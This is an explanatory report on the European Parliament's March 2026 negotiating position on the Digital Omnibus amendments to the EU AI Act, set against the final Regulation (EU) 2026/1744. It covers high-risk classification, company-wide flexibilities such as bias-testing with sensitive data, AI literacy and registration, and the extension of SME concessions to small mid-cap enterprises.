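# Company flexibilities, small mid-cap support and product-law exemptions in the European Parliament's March 2026 position on the AI Act

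## The AI Act's high-risk rules and the Parliament's vote of March 2026

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Commission (the EU's executive) proposed it in April 2021, the European Parliament and the Council (where national governments sit) reached a deal on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules apply in stages. On 19 November 2025, before most of them applied, the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. "Omnibus" is EU shorthand for one bill that changes many provisions.

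On 26 March 2026 the Parliament adopted its negotiating position on those amendments. The position would have eased some duties for companies, extended small-business support to somewhat larger firms, and taken AI in products such as medical devices, toys and machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. It never became law. The Parliament and the Council later agreed on the text that did, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which differs considerably from the March position, particularly on regulated products.

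### How the Act sorts AI systems

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of the internet for faces to fill recognition databases. The second covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell only if the systems meet a long set of requirements. The third covers limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, for which a company's main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. All other systems are minimal risk, and companies have almost no duties for them.

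The duties also depend on a company's role, and most of the high-risk duties fall on providers. A provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses it professionally. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool, the bank is the deployer and the firm that built the tool is the provider.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. One is through a list of uses, Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area count. The full list, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy of *Annex III*, includes software that filters job applications or scores a person's creditworthiness, but excludes software that detects financial fraud. The deciding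 factor is the purpose for which the provider intends the system, as Germany's regulator explains in its guide, the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*. The same language model could therefore be high-risk in a recruitment tool and nearly free of duties in a tool that sorts customer emails.

Annex III has an escape clause. Under the 2024 wording in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which is the case where it only

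- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed,
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or
- prepares the ground for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Providers decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk, and must record their decision before selling the system.

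The other route, in Article 6(1), depends on product law, meaning the EU's safety legislation for a given kind of product. An AI system is high-risk under this route only if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an outside body before the product goes on sale. These bodies, called notified bodies, are independent organisations that a member state has designated. A safety component is, roughly, a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

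### What a provider of a high-risk system must do

The requirements are the same for both routes. The provider has to

- run a risk management system over the whole life of the AI system, with regular reviews (Article 9);
- train, validate and test the system on data that meet quality criteria (Article 10);
- draw up technical documentation before sale, build in automatic logging of events, and supply instructions that let deployers interpret the output (Articles 11 to 13);
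- design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14);
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15);
- keep a quality management system, that is, written procedures for how the firm itself designs, tests and monitors its systems (Article 17);
- put the system through a conformity assessment before sale, then monitor it in use and report serious incidents (Articles 43, 72 and 73).

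Providers of many Annex III systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. For products, Article 43(3) adds the AI requirements to the procedure that the product's own law already prescribes, so a medical device maker would go through one assessment covering both sets of rules.

### Sections A and B of Annex I

That last arrangement applies only to some products. Annex I, reproduced in full in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, originally listed twenty product laws in two sections, and the AI Act works very differently in each.

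Section A listed twelve laws, which cover machinery, toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (laboratory tests on blood and other samples). The Act applies directly to high-risk AI in these products, in addition to the product law.

Section B listed eight laws, nearly all about transport (cars, tractors, motorcycles, ships' equipment, railways and civil aviation). Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to products under these laws, and the requirements listed above are not among them. Instead, the Act amends the transport laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account whenever it writes detailed rules under them. A carmaker therefore has no AI Act duties for a high-risk braking system until the Commission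 puts equivalent duties into vehicle law. Recital 27 of the 2026 regulation (recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law) gives the timing only as "in due course".

Moving a law from Section A to Section B leaves the AI in the products it covers formally high-risk but removes the duties that normally follow, at least until new ones are written. In March 2026 the Parliament voted to do this for all of Section A, but the final law did it only for machinery.

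### Why the EU reopened the Act

EU institutions most often cited lateness as the reason. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission reported delays in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies, and a lack of harmonised standards, guidance and compliance tools.

The missing standards probably did the most damage. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a type of European technical standard, is legally presumed to comply with the law. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, so a provider without a standard has to guess what an authority will accept. Makers of regulated products had a further problem. Some product laws let them assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3), they keep that option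 only if they also apply harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. Without these, they would have to go to a notified body, and the member states were also behind schedule in designating those.

This is a good argument for more time but a weaker one for lighter duties, because the standards are still expected. Respondents to the Commission's call for evidence split roughly along that line. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, reports that several business representatives wanted a new timeline, while NGOs and citizens contested the need for one. Small firms asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes in the law. The call drew 513 responses, but it covered the EU's whole digital package, not just the AI Act.

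The case for lighter duties came mainly from the EU's competitiveness agenda, which predates the trouble with the standards. The Council recounted the agenda's history in a press release that the EU's diplomatic service republished as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024, reports by two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, set out the EU's economic weaknesses, and that November EU leaders meeting in Budapest called for a "simplification revolution". From February 2025 the Commission produced ten omnibus packages on subjects from farming to chemicals, the seventh of which includes the AI amendments. Niestadt noted that Draghi's report blamed accumulating regulation for raising compliance costs and keeping firms out of markets. The report also asked for special consideration for small and medium-sized companies, and the March position's support for "small mid-caps"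 stems from that request.

The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment. It said its amendments were "technical in nature" and left no policy options that could usefully be compared. Niestadt pointed out that some stakeholders disagreed, and that under the institutions' agreement on law-making, initiatives in the Commission's work programme should as a general rule come with an impact assessment. The Commission did publish a staff working document with cost estimates, but it covered the Commission's amendments and not those the Parliament later added.

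### The new dates

Under the final law, the high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the 2024 Act had set, and to AI in products under Annex I from 2 August 2028, twelve months later than it had set.

The Commission had proposed that the rules start six months (for Annex III) or twelve months (for Annex I) after it confirmed that standards or other tools were available, with the dates above only as outer limits. The Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, also asked for fixed dates, while SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the start tied to the standards. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but the rules could apply before the standards are ready, and small firms are least able to manage without them. The Commission estimated that the later timeline would save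 businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

Each extra month of postponement also adds to the number of high-risk systems that may never have to meet the requirements. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Recital 39 of the final law extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model, so a maker that sells one unit in time can keep selling the unchanged design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

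### From proposal to law

Both the Parliament and the Council must agree to a regulation of this kind. Each adopts its own position, and their negotiators then work out a common text in meetings called trilogues, with the Commission's help. The Council adopted its position first, on 13 March 2026. It kept most of the Commission's proposal, according to *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a one-page comparison for members ahead of the plenary vote.

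Two parliamentary committees shared the file, so it had two rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through Parliament and negotiate on its behalf. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, represented the Internal Market and Consumer Protection committee, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group, represented the Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs committee. The committees adopted their joint position on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, Kokalari said she wanted overlaps with product law removed and that Europe should "not punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products", while McNamara welcomed a compromise that at least the centrist parties could accept.

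The full Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions. Apart from the new dates, a ban on AI "nudifier" apps and a short delay for watermarking, its press release, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), named three groups of measures:

- more flexibility for companies, with permission to process personal data in order to detect and correct bias as the example;
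- the extension of small-business support to small mid-cap enterprises, firms that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise;
- "less stringent" AI Act obligations for products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys.

The amendments would have exempted those products from all of the Act's direct requirements, so "less stringent" understates the change.

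Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May. The two committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light*, 2026). The plenary gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). With abstentions included, support had fallen from 89% in March to 65%. Most of the lost support turned into abstentions, and the votes against hardly rose. Szczepanski's *AI Omnibus* (2026) attributed part of the change to the right-wing Patriots for Europe group, which refused to back the final compromise, and to French members of the Socialists and Renew (McNamara's group), who largely abstained.

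The European Parliament's position of 16 June replaced its amendments of 26 March, according to a footnote to the June resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved the law on 29 June. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III systems would otherwise have started to apply.

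## Rules eased for companies of every size

Part of the Digital Omnibus on AI applied to companies of every size. The Commission proposed relaxing the rules on using sensitive data, training staff and registering AI systems. The Parliament's March position gave companies less relief on all three than the Commission had proposed. It also let companies reuse some paperwork, which the Commission had not proposed, and added a burden for suppliers whose AI ends up in another company's high-risk system. The final law mostly follows the March position, with some important changes in wording.

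The two committees' report, the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026), gives the wording of that position article by article, with each amendment beside the Commission's text. The plenary vote "largely confirmed" the committees' version, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026).

| Measure | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | March position | Enacted law |
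|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data for finding bias | Providers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | All providers and deployers, if necessary | All; "strictly" for providers of high-risk systems only | All, if strictly necessary |
| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | No duty for companies | Companies must support it | Companies must support it |
| Registering systems judged not high-risk | Yes | No | Yes, with a shorter form | Yes, with a shorter form |
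| Reusing a data protection assessment | No explicit rule | No change | Compulsory | Optional |
| Template for monitoring plans | Binding | None, only guidance | Part of guidance, due February 2027 | Voluntary, due September 2027 |
| Suppliers' duty to help | Supplier of the original system | No change | Suppliers of general-purpose models too | Supplier of the original system; written agreements for models |

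### Sensitive data for finding bias

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids companies to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. The ban protects privacy but makes discrimination harder to find. A company that does not know the ethnic origin of job applicants cannot easily tell whether its software treats one group worse than another. The GDPR permits exceptions for reasons of substantial public interest if a law provides for them with safeguards. Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act contained such an exception, which let providers of high-risk systems use this data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

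That exception covered only providers of high-risk AI. The Commission proposed a new Article 4a that would cover all providers and deployers of AI systems and models. The Parliament accepted this broader scope, and it remains in the final law. Recital 9 of the European Union's 2026 regulation gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias can keep certain groups from public services.

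Moving the exception to a new article also made it available sooner. Article 10 belongs to the high-risk requirements, which now start in December 2027 at the earliest. Article 4a is among the Act's general provisions, which already apply, so companies have been able to use it since the law entered into force on 27 July 2026. Providers needed the earlier date because complying on the first day means looking for bias beforehand.

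A company that relies on Article 4a must obey ordinary data protection law and also meet six conditions, which the legislators took over from the 2024 rule:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The company limits reuse of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
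- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data could not achieve the same aim.

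A firm that sells software for ranking job applications, a high-risk use under Annex III, might suspect that the software marks down applicants from an ethnic minority. The firm would first have to consider a test without real ethnic data, such as feeding the software pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. If that is enough to find and correct the bias, the firm has no permission to use real ethnic data.

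But the bias may come from something that invented CVs do not reproduce, such as the schools that minority applicants tend to have attended. The firm could then obtain the ethnic origin of real applicants, replace their names with codes, and let only a few named analysts open the file. Suppose the analysts find that the software shortlists 30% of majority applicants but only 18% of equally qualified minority applicants. The firm then retrains the software, checks that the gap has closed, deletes the ethnic data and records why it needed them.

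The ban on sharing makes this harder. People apply to an employer, not to the firm that wrote its software, and on a literal reading the employer could not use Article 4a to send their ethnic data to that firm or, it seems, to an outside auditor. Under the 2024 rule the employer could not use the exception either, because it is a deployer. It can now run the test on its own applicants, which is probably the most useful part of the change. The extension to deployers and to other AI systems permits testing but does not require it, whereas providers of high-risk systems must look for bias under Article 10 once the requirements apply.

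The institutions disagreed mainly about how much a company must need sensitive data before it may process it. The 2024 Act required the processing to be "strictly necessary", while the Commission proposed "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. On 20 January 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the proposal. In a press release the next day, EDPB and EDPS (2026) supported the aim of simplification but insisted that it not lower the protection of fundamental rights. Pingen, in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*, describes the wider permission to use sensitive data as a central concern of the opinion.

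A law firm's summary, Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists what the two bodies wanted changed. They asked the legislators to

- restore the standard of strict necessity,
- confine the exception to cases where the risk from bias is sufficiently serious,
- give examples in the recitals of systems outside the high-risk category that would justify it, and
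- make clear that data protection authorities remain the main supervisors of such processing.

The March position restored "strictly" for providers of high-risk systems but let all other companies use sensitive data where "necessary". Digital Policy Alert's *EDPB and EDPS adopted Joint Opinion 1/2026 on Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the two bodies had asked for the strict standard across all AI systems and models. The accompanying recital referred to strict necessity without distinguishing between companies. The European Parliament's official summary of the vote uses "necessary" for the companies that newly gained the permission and "strictly necessary" for the aim of the safeguards. Read literally, the article would have set the looser test for lower-risk AI, where the case for handling sensitive data is usually weaker. This may have been a drafting slip, and the final law uses "strictly"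 for all companies.

It is debatable how much that one word changes. A company must already show that other data would not work, which excludes most needless uses. Strict necessity probably does more to limit how much data a company collects, for example whether the recruitment firm may collect the ethnic origin of 500 applicants or all 50,000.

The legislators did not adopt a threshold for how serious the risk must be. For deployers and for AI outside the high-risk category, the Parliament instead listed the kinds of harm that the bias must be likely to cause: effects on people's health and safety, a negative impact on fundamental rights, or discrimination that EU law prohibits. The final law kept this list, which is broad enough to cover almost any bias against an ethnic or religious group. The request for examples led to the one about permits and licences. Neither Article 4a nor its recital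 names an authority responsible for supervision, though Article 2(7) confirms that data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act.

### AI literacy of staff

Article 4 covers far more companies than the high-risk rules because it applies to every provider and deployer of any AI system, including an office whose staff use a chatbot to draft letters. The 2024 version, which took effect in February 2025, required these companies to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. AI literacy means roughly the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks.

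The Commission wanted to replace this duty with a provision under which it and the member states would only encourage companies to train their staff. The Commission argued that a single rule did not suit every kind of company, and that the duty added to compliance costs, especially for smaller firms. The data protection authorities recommended in their joint opinion that the obligation on companies stay in place, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation*. Within the Parliament, the Committee on Culture and Education proposed deleting the Commission's entire justification for the change.

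In March the Parliament voted for a weaker AI literacy duty. It would have required companies to "take measures to support the improvement of AI literacy" and explicitly exempted them from guaranteeing a specific level for any individual. The final law uses nearly the same wording, with "development" instead of "improvement".

The new wording requires companies to help their staff learn about AI, whereas the 2024 wording required them to do their best to make sure that staff understood it. Suppose an employee of a law firm copies court rulings that a chatbot has invented into a legal brief. Under the 2024 wording, an authority could have asked whether the firm had done its best to make sure that the employee knew about this risk. Now it can ask only whether the firm took suitable measures to help its staff learn. A short course might be enough, but the company must still consider what its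 staff already know, where they will use the AI and whom it will affect, so a hospital would have to do more than an advertising agency. The duty is still a legal one, since Article 99 requires member states to set penalties for any infringement of the Act, but a company that has made a reasonable attempt is now unlikely to be penalised.

The March position would also have required the Commission to issue guidance on how companies can fulfil the duty and, together with the member states, to promote AI literacy in the general population, possibly through public-private partnerships. The final law is narrower, and the article no longer mentions the general population. The Commission must publish practical examples for companies, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states coordinate their work on the Act, must adopt recommendations. The recital restores the Commission's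 argument about the burden on smaller enterprises, which the Parliament had deleted.

### Registering systems that providers judge not high-risk

Providers that use the exemption in Annex III, for example for a narrow procedural task, have an interest in judging their own systems not high-risk, since that frees them from nearly all the high-risk duties. The 2024 Act therefore required them to record the assessment and, before selling the system, to register it in an EU database that is largely open to the public (Article 49(2)).

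The Commission proposed to abolish the registration and keep only the written assessment, which national authorities could demand to see. It considered registration disproportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. This argument is weak because only the provider has checked whether the risk is insignificant. An authority can ask for an assessment only if it knows that the system exists, and a rejected job applicant or a journalist could not ask for it. Reed Smith reports that the data protection authorities firmly opposed abolishing registration and warned that it would significantly reduce providers' accountability.

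The Parliament voted to keep the registration, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", and only shortened the form. The final law does the same. Both remove two items from the information the provider must submit under Section B of Annex VIII: the member states where the system is available, and a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk.

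Deleting the list of countries deprives the public of little, but deleting the summary of grounds removes the most informative part of the form. Someone who looks up a tool for sorting CVs will still find the provider's name, the tool's purpose and the exemption the provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks that sorting CVs is a narrow procedural task. That reasoning remains in the assessment, which authorities can request. Dropping the summary also seems to save companies little work, since a provider that has already written the full assessment could summarise it in a few sentences.

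### Reusing paperwork

Some companies have to prove similar things under several EU laws. The Parliament tried to reduce this duplication for fundamental rights assessments and cybersecurity, where the Commission had proposed nothing.

Article 27 requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess, before first use, how the system may affect people's fundamental rights. It covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Many of them must also carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and the two assessments overlap, for instance on the system's purpose and whom it could harm. Under the 2024 Act, the rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection one where they cover the same ground, which left it unclear whether a bank, for example, could copy the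 relevant passages.

Under the March position, the bank would have had to refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or insert them. The final law changed "shall" to "may", which is more sensible for a measure meant to ease work because a bank that prefers a single self-contained document can still write one. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that deals with AI, has to provide a questionnaire template, which must now leave room for these cross-references where relevant. The bank still has to answer the questions that only the AI Act raises, such as how its staff will oversee the system.

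The cybersecurity amendment makes an existing rule clearer but gives companies no new relief. Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including connected devices and software. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system that meets those requirements already counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The Parliament voted in March to repeat this rule in Article 42 of the AI Act, and the final law does so. According to recital 19, the purpose is to make the rule more visible, and the relation between the two laws should stay the same. Companies must also still show that a system is accurate and robust, which Article 15 requires separately.

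Providers of high-risk AI systems must monitor them after sale under a written plan (Article 72), and the 2024 Act instructed the Commission to set a binding template for it. The Commission proposed to issue guidance instead, so that providers could fit the plan to their own organisation. The Parliament accepted guidance but wanted it by 2 February 2027, including a template with the elements that a plan should contain.

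The final law requires guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, and recital 41 describes the template as voluntary. This seems better than a binding template or none, because a large company with its own compliance department can design its own plan, while a firm without one can fill in the form. The date is less helpful, because providers of Annex III systems will have three months between the template deadline and the start of the high-risk rules, whereas the Parliament's date would have given them ten.

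### What suppliers owe to companies that build on their AI

The Parliament's amendments to Article 25 added duties rather than easing them. The article covers companies that become legally responsible for an AI system they did not build, for example by changing its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If a recruitment agency buys a general tool for analysing text and adapts it to rank job applicants, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then has to document how the tool was built and how accurate it is, although another company built it and holds most of the information.

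For this reason the 2024 Act already required the original provider to cooperate with the new one, share the necessary information and give the technical access that could reasonably be expected. The original provider could avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

The Commission proposed no change to these rules. The Parliament voted to spell out the help that a supplier owes:

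- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance,
- information on known limitations and on the ways in which the system fails, and
- technical access for testing and validation.

Parliament also wanted to extend the duty to providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The 2024 duty applies to the supplier of an AI *system*, and a model is only a component of one. If the recruitment agency's tool ran on another company's language model, the agency might get help from the toolmaker but would have no such claim on the model's developer, who may be the only one able to explain certain failures. Article 53 already required developers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to companies that build on them, so the main gain would have been access for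 testing. The March wording left it unclear whether a model developer could avoid the duty with a clause in its terms, because the exemption mentions only the initial provider and "its AI system".

The final law keeps the list of what suppliers must provide but softens it by applying the items "where relevant" and limiting technical access to "targeted" access. The law leaves model developers out of this duty and instead names AI models in Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The agreement must specify the information, access and assistance that the provider needs to comply fully. This could give the agency as much as the Parliament's version would have, but the agency has to negotiate the details, and a small firm has little leverage over a large model developer.

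The Parliament did succeed in attaching fines to breaches of Article 25(2) and (4). The final law adds them to the list in Article 99(4), where the general ceiling is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The March position would have made "third parties" in general liable, but the final law refers to "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator includes developers of general-purpose models but not every firm that supplies a tool or a component.

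A supplier can still avoid the duty to cooperate by adding a sentence to its terms of use, and the possibility of a fine gives it a new reason to do so. Model developers have a different problem, because Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools and components but not general-purpose models. Read literally, it requires a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on that model, even though the developer often cannot know who uses it.

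## Support extended to small mid-cap enterprises

The 2024 AI Act made several concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), including simpler technical documentation and lower caps on fines. A company that grew too large to be an SME lost them. The Commission proposed to extend most of the concessions to small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs), the next size up. The Parliament accepted this in March 2026 but cut back the relief on fines, and the final law follows the Parliament on that point.

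A small mid-cap that sells a high-risk AI system must meet the same requirements as a multinational, but it can document compliance in a simpler form and faces smaller fines for most violations.

### Which firms qualify

The 2024 Act mentioned SMEs many times but did not include them in its list of definitions. The final law adds SMEs and SMCs to that list by referring to two Commission recommendations, 2003/361/EC for SMEs and (EU) 2025/1099 for SMCs. Recommendations are not binding on their own, but the reference gives their size limits legal force under the AI Act. The Commission had proposed both definitions, and the Parliament did not change them in March.

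| Category | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance-sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro enterprise | Fewer than 10 | Up to €2 million | Up to €2 million |
| Small enterprise | Fewer than 50 | Up to €10 million | Up to €10 million |
| Medium-sized enterprise | Fewer than 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap enterprise | Fewer than 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

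A firm has to stay within the staff limit but only one of the two financial limits. A software company with 300 employees, €170 million in turnover and €90 million in assets is therefore a small mid-cap, even though its turnover is over the limit. The limits for small mid-caps are exactly three times those for medium-sized enterprises. The definitions make no exception for start-ups, so a start-up with 800 employees is a large company, even though the Act often uses the phrase "SMEs, including start-ups".

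A firm must sometimes add other companies' figures to its own, so that a subsidiary of a large group cannot pass as a small business. Under the 2003 recommendation, two companies are partner enterprises if one holds at least 25% of the other's capital or voting rights without controlling it. The firm must then add its partner's staff, turnover and assets in proportion to the holding. If one company controls the other, usually through a majority of the votes, they are linked enterprises, and the firm must add all of the other company's figures. The 2025 recommendation also defines partner and linked enterprises, according to a note by the Council of the EU (2025), and it counts staff in annual work units, so two half-time workers count as one.

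Suppose a firm that makes exam-grading software has 200 employees and €30 million in turnover, which makes it an SME. If a publisher with 500 employees and €100 million in turnover buys 40% of it, the firm has to add 200 employees and €40 million to its own figures. The new totals of 400 employees and €70 million make it a small mid-cap. If the publisher buys 60%, the totals rise to 700 employees and €130 million, which is still within the small mid-cap limits. But if the buyer has 5,000 employees, a stake of just 25% adds 1,250 employees and makes the firm a large company.

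The 2003 recommendation relaxes these rules in ways that matter to young technology firms. Venture capital funds and universities, among other investors, can hold between 25% and 50% of a firm without becoming its partner enterprise, provided they do not control it. A firm that exceeds the limits through its own growth keeps its SME status until it has done so for two consecutive accounting years.

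### Higher limits in other laws

A separate bill, COM(2025) 501, creates a second definition of a small mid-cap. It extends SME concessions to these firms in laws on data protection, trade defence, securities and batteries, among others. The Commission wanted this bill to use the limits in the table as well. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid cap companies* (2026), a post on a financial regulation law blog, reports that the negotiators agreed on higher ones. A firm must have fewer than 1,000 employees and either turnover of up to €200 million or assets of up to €172 million. These limits are four times those for SMEs. During the Council's discussions in 2025, some national governments had asked for the employee limit to be raised to 1,000.

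The higher limits do not apply to the AI Act, whose definition still refers to the 2025 recommendation and its limit of 750 employees. The agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), adds the higher limits only to the laws that the bill amends, and the AI Act is not one of them. Negotiators had settled the AI amendments on 7 May, about a month before they agreed on the higher limits.

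The separate bill was not yet law in late November 2026. The Parliament adopted the regulation on small mid-caps by 572 votes to 44, with 42 abstentions, according to *Imprese*, a 24 November report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. Two days later, the Council still had to formally approve it, according to *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026), an article on the Czech news site První zprávy. The article also gives the Commission's estimate that nearly 38,000 firms would qualify under the original limits.

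Once the bill takes effect, a firm with 900 employees and €180 million in turnover will be a small mid-cap under the GDPR but a large company under the AI Act. A recruitment software firm of that size has to comply with both laws, so it will need to check its status under each. The bill requires the Commission to report within five years on how the definition works, with an overview of the differing definitions in EU law and, where appropriate, a proposal to change them.

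The Commission could remove the mismatch sooner by raising the limits in its own recommendation, but it is unclear whether the limits in the AI Act would then change automatically. The AI amendments do not specify which version of the recommendation they refer to, whereas the separate bill specifies the original version.

### The reason for the extension

Recital 6 of the European Union's 2026 regulation explains that firms that outgrow the SME category suddenly face the rules for large enterprises. The agreed text of the separate bill calls this a "cliff-effect". Both texts describe small mid-caps as faster-growing, more innovative and more digitised than SMEs, but with similar difficulties with administrative work.

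Under the 2024 Act, an SME with €50 million in turnover faced a maximum fine of €1.5 million for most breaches. If it grew just past the SME limits, the maximum rose to €15 million. This gave firms near the limits a reason to put off hiring or split themselves up, though the recitals offer no evidence that the AI Act in particular has had this effect.

Under the extension, firms would lose most of the concessions at 750 employees instead of 250. This is an improvement because a firm with 750 employees can more easily pay for a compliance department. But the argument that growing firms face a sudden change in rules applies to only some of the firms that benefit. According to the Council of the EU text, around 20% of small mid-caps were SMEs three years earlier. Most of the others have had longer to get used to the rules for large companies. The better argument for supporting them is that they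 still have far fewer lawyers and engineers than the multinationals they compete with.

In its recital, the Commission proposed extending the Act's measures for small-scale providers to small mid-caps. In March the Parliament added "where appropriate" and a condition that the extension safeguard the Act's level of protection. The final law keeps both additions and withholds several SME concessions from small mid-caps.

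### Technical documentation

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk system must contain. This includes how the system works, how the provider developed it, the data used, the test results, the human oversight arrangements and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. The documentation for a complex system can run to hundreds of pages.

Article 11 lets SMEs, and now SMCs, supply this information "in a simplified manner". The Commission must create a form for this, and firms that choose the simplified route must use it. The Parliament left this part of the proposal unchanged in March, and the final law adopts it.

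The form can allow shorter answers, but the documentation must still contain at least all the elements in Annex IV and show that the system meets the requirements. The exam software firm could perhaps summarise its test results in a table instead of writing a full report, but it could not leave them out. How much work this saves will depend on the form. Article 11 sets no deadline for the form, so a firm that has to document an Annex III system by December 2027 may need to start before it exists.

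Notified bodies must accept the form. Without this rule, a cautious notified body might ask for the full documentation anyway. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems, so the rule matters mainly to makers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and makers of products that need an outside check under their own safety laws, such as many medical devices. Makers of medical devices must also supply the documents that medical device law requires, which the AI Act's form does not shorten.

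Small mid-caps do not get the lower conformity assessment fees that the Act provides for SMEs. Article 62 requires these fees to take account of SMEs' needs and to be reduced in proportion to their size. The Commission did not propose adding small mid-caps to that article, and neither the Parliament's March position nor the final law added them.

### Quality management

Two articles adapt the quality management system's written procedures to the firm's size, but small mid-caps benefit from only one.

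Article 17(2) requires the procedures to be proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation. A multinational may need separate teams for testing, data management and incident reports, while a firm with 300 employees could reasonably give all three jobs to a few people. The 2024 Act already applied this principle to every provider. The amendment, which the Parliament accepted as proposed, only adds that it applies "in particular" to SMEs and SMCs. That may help a small mid-cap in a dispute with an inspector, but it changes little. The article still requires providers to apply the rigour needed to make their systems comply, whatever their size.

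Article 63 lets some firms comply with certain parts of the quality management system in a simplified way. The Commission has to specify those parts in guidelines. The 2024 Act allowed this only for micro enterprises without partner or linked enterprises, and the Commission proposed extending it to all SMEs. The European Parliament's committee report added "and micro enterprises", which had no effect because micro enterprises are already SMEs. Neither version mentioned small mid-caps, and the final law does not either. Some summaries wrongly report that the Parliament extended Article 63 to them.

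The final law also restores the condition on partner and linked enterprises, so fewer SMEs qualify than under the Commission's proposal. Recital 28 still states that the simplification should cover "all SMEs, including start-ups", but a recital cannot override the wording of an article.

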